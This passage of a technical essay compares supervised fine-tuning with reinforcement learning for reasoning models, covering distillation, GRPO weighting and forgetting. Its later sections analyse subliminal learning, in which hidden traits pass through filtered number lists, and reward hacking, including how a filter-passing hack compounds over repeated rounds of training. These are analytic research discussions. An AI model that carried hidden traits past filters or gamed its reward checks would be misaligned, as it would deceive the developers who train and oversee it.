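Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that s1 needed so little data because the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and SFT only activated its ability to reason. Yang (2026), one of s1's lead authors, goes further in the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, claiming that fine-tuning taught the model to express an ability it already had, and that no later training can bring out an ability the model did not gain in pretraining.

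Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for activation. They gave untrained student models several attempts at each olympiad problem and used the answer key to pick the best one. With between 2 and 16 attempts, the untrained students matched the fine-tuned students' single-attempt performance. Students that still failed after many attempts gained little from fine-tuning. For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts and improved only marginally after training on 17,000 examples.

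LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, worked about as well as full fine-tuning in the same study. Earlier research had found LoRA poor at teaching new knowledge, so this too suggests that the students had little new knowledge to learn.

Results on data size are mixed. Li and colleagues found that about 16,000 traces raised a 32B student's average from 54.2% to 69.4%, and that more data kept helping. Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 63.9% after training on 1,000 examples and only 65.8% after training on 100,000 from another dataset.

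The 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled with 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1. Yang calls it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's score. The two models also had different teachers. Hwang and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 traces from R1 instead of Gemini, and it reached 64.4%, which closes more than half of the gap. The remaining eight points amount to two or three problems, so a better teacher may have mattered more than a larger dataset.

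The activation view explains the results of small students less well. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved after training on 17,000 examples, but DeepSeek's distilled Llama of the same size reached 50.4% on AIME after 800,000. The two studies used different tests, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, if a model rarely finds a solution in eight attempts and later solves half the problems in a hard contest, the training probably taught it something new. Activation explains s1 fairly well but seems a poor description of distillation on DeepSeek's scale.

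The origin of the "existing" ability is also unclear. DeepSeek states that V3-Base's pretraining data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of pretraining. If other base models learned from similar pages, some of the reasoning that SFT activates may originally have come from another model.

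### Traits hidden in numbers

A student can also pick up unrelated traits from its teacher through subliminal learning, which Azarbal and colleagues considered as an explanation for their reward hacking result. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with open models. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and in some cases it then names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

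In deliberative alignment, the traces contain explicit discussion of the policy that OpenAI deletes from the prompt, whereas the number lists contain no mention of cats.

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes a likely mechanism, in which the system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector by imitating the output. Such a vector would presumably mean something different inside an unrelated model. The same paper cautions that experiments with favorite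 animals can't show whether the student acquires the preference or just the concept of the animal.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding, but the strength varied with the trait, task and model, and one model, Ministral, showed no effect. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA. In their open models, it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it also depended on the prompt. In one setup, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues, however, found the effect reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI has not disclosed.

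*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in RL, where a trait can pass from a judge model to a student through the judge's scores, though only for some combinations of models and traits.

DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students are unlikely to inherit traits this way because they don't share a base model with their teacher. The risk is higher for R1, because R1-Zero wrote its cold-start traces and both models started from V3-Base. DeepSeek filtered those traces for correct answers and readable text, but a trace carrying a hidden trait could pass both checks.

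## How far this differs from reinforcement learning

SFT on filtered samples and reinforcement learning both make a model's correct answers more probable. With the simplest reward, they push the model's weights in the same direction, although people arguing about AI safety often treat them as opposites. Several of the differences researchers have measured come from who wrote the training text.

### The same gradient

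Write y for a whole sample, meaning the trace and its answer, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model assigns to it. Let the reward R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. RL tries to increase the expected reward:

J = Σ p(y|x) R(y), summed over all possible samples y

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest. Since ∇p equals p ∇log p, the gradient of J is:

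∇J = Σ p(y|x) R(y) ∇log p(y|x)

This is called the policy gradient. It is an average over the model's own samples, so a developer can estimate it by drawing samples and averaging R(y) ∇log p(y|x). Wrong samples have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing. Each correct sample contributes ∇log p(y|x), the direction in which SFT would move the weights if y were a target text.

Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation and describe STaR as an approximation to it. The match is exact only while the samples come from the current weights, which is no longer true after the first update. STaR took 40 training steps on its first batch of traces and 20% more in each later round. It also picked the most likely token instead of sampling, and it restarted training from the original model, which had not generated the later traces. When a separate teacher model generates the traces, the derivation no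 longer applies, although the loss is the same.

In practice, RL also departs from the formula. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 samples and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so every update after the first used samples generated by slightly older weights. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the RL method used for R1, corrects for this, which ordinary SFT does not. GRPO multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when it was generated, and clips this ratio to limit the effect of extreme values.

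### Eight samples

GRPO also weights samples differently from filtered SFT, which gives each correct sample a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. GRPO takes a group of samples for one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If the model gets two of eight samples right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct sample then gets a weight of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

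| Correct samples out of 8 | Filtered SFT: correct / wrong | GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 7 | 1 / 0 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 / – | 0 / – |

GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes and rare failures. If all eight sampled answers to a question are correct, the question provides no training signal in GRPO, while filtered SFT still trains on all eight.

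The negative weights come from subtracting the same number from every reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only makes the estimate less noisy. This is because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the average of ∇log p over the model's own samples is zero. But the noise can matter. If the model always answers a question correctly, there is nothing to improve, yet filtered SFT still favors the eight solutions that happened to be sampled over equally good ones that weren't. Over many updates, this could narrow the range of solutions the model produces.

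*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same math questions. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 questions, and filtered SFT trained it on the correct ones. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three math tests from 23.6% to 52.3%, about the same as PPO (52.5%) and four points below GRPO (56.3%). With the ratio correction and clipping added, filtered SFT reached 56.1%. On this model, almost all of the gap with GRPO came from how filtered SFT handled stale samples, and very little came from ignoring wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B reached 27.6% with the corrected version and 28.4% with GRPO.

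The corrected version learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds and then slowed. By then its outputs had become much less varied, and Xiong and colleagues think it had stopped exploring new solutions. A looser clipping rule kept the outputs more varied and improved performance in the later rounds.

They also found that wrong answers can do harm. A plain policy gradient with a reward of −1 for wrong answers improved most when they left out questions on which all four answers were wrong. GRPO's formula ignores those questions, and so does a filter that keeps only correct answers.

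### Distillation against RL at 32B

A stronger teacher changes the comparison because the student can learn from solutions it would not have found on its own. DeepSeek tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on the 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

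Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reported the opposite in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). A 32B Qwen model trained with DAPO, an open RL recipe, averaged 93.6% on three math tests, compared with 91.4% for one distilled from R1.

Both comparisons used R1 as the teacher, so the teacher can't explain their disagreement, but the RL recipe might. A third 32B model, which SimpleRL-Zoo trained by RL on easier questions, averaged only 85.1% in the same tests, well below the distilled model. Neither comparison trained both methods on the same questions, and Javaheri and colleagues tested finished models that other groups had released.

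Javaheri and colleagues also used easier tests, on which both models scored above 90%, and limited answers to 2,048 tokens, less than half the average length of DeepSeek's distillation examples. The distilled model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 under this limit, while DeepSeek reports 94.3%, so the limit may have cut some answers short. It could also have lowered the DAPO model's scores.

Javaheri and colleagues compared RL with fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, using the same questions for both, in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. RL scored higher on seven of the eight models. The margin was small for Qwen2.5-7B (82.2% against 80.1%) and large for Llama-3.1-8B (64.7% against 36.6%). However, the teacher was usually a 14B Qwen model that had itself been trained with RL and was much weaker than R1. Filtering its traces for correct answers added only about half a point for Qwen2.5-7B. Using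 Qwen3-14B, a newer model, as the teacher instead lowered the student's score to 54.4%, below the 70.0% it had before any training. Javaheri and colleagues note that students can struggle to learn from much more capable teachers. The token limit is another possible cause, since Qwen3 models often write long traces.

SFT and RL can also be combined. DeepSeek's distilled student benefited from RL that had been run on a model with 671 billion parameters, so the experiment compared RL on a small model with RL on a large model followed by SFT on the small one. Javaheri and colleagues combined the methods on models of up to 3 billion parameters and found that distillation followed by RL beat either one alone.

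### Learning to turn back

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that the same SFT loss can fail on one dataset of correct solutions and succeed on another. It represents reasoning as a walk through a maze. From a fork, W corridors lead to W end points, one of which is the target. Each corridor has K sections, and each section has L parallel paths. The model chooses each step based only on its last step and doesn't know which corridor is right, so it often has to come back from a wrong one.

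SFT on shortest paths teaches the model to keep moving forward. But a shortest path never turns back, so SFT leaves the model's behavior on the way back from a dead end as it was after pretraining. At the end of each section nearer the fork, the model chooses at random among one path toward the fork and L paths back toward the dead end. The expected time to find the target therefore grows in proportion to W × L^K.

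RL rewards reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each step. The model learns to keep going back once it has turned around, and the expected time grows only in proportion to W × K. In a simulation with 15 corridors of 15 sections and five parallel paths per section, the RL model needed about 900 steps, compared with an L^K of about 30 billion.

Wei and Kim then prove that SFT on the RL model's walks also reduces the time to the order of W × K. Those walks include examples of turning back, which the shortest paths lack. DeepSeek made a similar complaint about human-written solutions.

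The theorems do not cover SFT on a model's own filtered walks. Without a limit on length, a filter that checks only whether a walk reaches the target would keep every walk, because even random wandering eventually reaches it. Training on all of them would not change the model on average, so the length penalty is essential to the RL result.

### Generalization and forgetting

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a deep difference. It compares RL with further SFT, using equal computation, on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial SFT. In one task, the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model follows directions through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further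 tests changed the cards' color or the city.

| Test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new color | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

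RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. But the methods differed in more than the loss: SFT used prepared answers, while RL used the model's own attempts, which the model could revise after feedback from a checking program. On the text version of the card game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.48 with one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the loss, the source of the text or the feedback was responsible. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the data and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the gap in models that take images.

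In this experiment, RL failed on the base model without SFT because the checker could not score the model's rambling answers. RL also could not restore performance on the new rule after too much SFT had overfitted the model to the old one.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the effect of the loss function from that of the data. They studied forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. They trained a 3B Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for RL and SFT, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved old abilities much better than SFT.

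On the science questions, they compared four methods:

| | Trains on correct answers only | Also trains on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own fresh samples | Filtered self-training | GRPO |
| Fixed or external answers | SFT | SimPO, which contrasts good and bad answers |

The methods in the top row behaved alike, as did those in the bottom row. Filtered self-training (SFT on the model's own correct answers) preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, and penalizing wrong answers made little difference.

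Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model gives correct answer A a probability of 0.6, correct answer B 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.3. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves A and B in the same 6-to-1 ratio, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.36. They prove that no other distribution with only correct answers is closer. A dataset in which every solution is B is also fully correct, but its divergence is 2.30. In a small image task, divergence from the original model predicted forgetting almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. The relationship was weaker in language models, but still strong.

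Two further tests suggest that the training data explains the difference in forgetting. In the image task, SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the original model caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

The difference in forgetting therefore comes from the source of the data, not the loss. This result applies most directly to training that draws fresh samples at every step. Rejection sampling fine-tuning draws one large batch and trains on it many times, so it falls between the two rows. The experiments used small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

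### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from answers it writes itself, as in RL, but a teacher model guides the training. For each token in the answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token at that point. One common score is log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores instead of the single score an answer checker would give.

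Ordinary and on-policy distillation also compare the student with the teacher in opposite directions. Ordinary distillation penalizes the student for giving low probability to text the teacher would write, so a weak student may spread its probability over solutions it can't carry out. On-policy distillation instead penalizes the student for writing text the teacher would not. Javaheri and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why their RL models were more accurate on a single attempt, while distilled models did better when allowed many attempts.

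DeepSeek merged the specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 this way, and *RL Starts before RL* (2026) proposes the method as preparation for RL.

The teacher can also be the student itself with extra information in its prompt. In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) analyze this method, called self-distillation, in a simplified theoretical setting where a hint identifies the important steps of a solution. Both self-distillation and SFT on full solutions can learn a single task. Self-distillation changes only the model's choices at the hinted steps, while SFT also changes the routine steps in between, which earlier tasks may depend on. However, self-distillation leaves some of the original model's mistakes in place. The proof also assumes that related tasks never require different choices at the same important step.

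On-policy distillation trains a model on its own scored samples, as RL does, but the scores measure how closely the model imitates a teacher, so neither "SFT" nor "RL" describes it well.

### Is SFT easier to predict?

Some people on LessWrong argue that SFT is safer than RL because its result is easier to predict. A developer can read the target texts before training and expect the model to imitate them. In RL, the developer specifies only a score, and the model may learn to raise it in a way nobody foresaw.

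There are good objections to the first half of this argument. Few developers could read all of a dataset as large as R1's, and reading it might not be enough. Azarbal and colleagues checked all 146 of their honest solutions, and training on them still made GPT-4o-mini cheat more. In the subliminal learning experiments, the data was only lists of numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT on another model's text can move a model further from its starting point than RL does, which makes side effects on unrelated tasks more likely.

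The second half of the argument is stronger, but it also applies to SFT on filtered samples, because a filter is a reward of 1 or 0. If a trace wrongly passes the filter, training makes similar traces more likely, whether the developer calls the method SFT or RL.

The number of times the selection repeats matters more. Suppose a model solves problems honestly 25% of the time, and one attempt in a million uses a hack that always passes the filter. The filter then keeps hacks at four times the rate of honest attempts. If the model learns to match the kept traces exactly, one round leaves the hack at about four in a million, which is still negligible. But if the developer repeats the loop with enough samples to include the hack, and the honest success rate stays at 25%, the factor of four compounds. After five rounds, about one attempt in a thousand uses the hack, and after ten rounds, about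 half do. A single round of rejection sampling is therefore fairly predictable in this respect, while a long run of expert iteration carries much the same risk as RL. The developer can still stop between rounds and read the traces, but in the fifth round they would need to read about a thousand to expect to find one hack.
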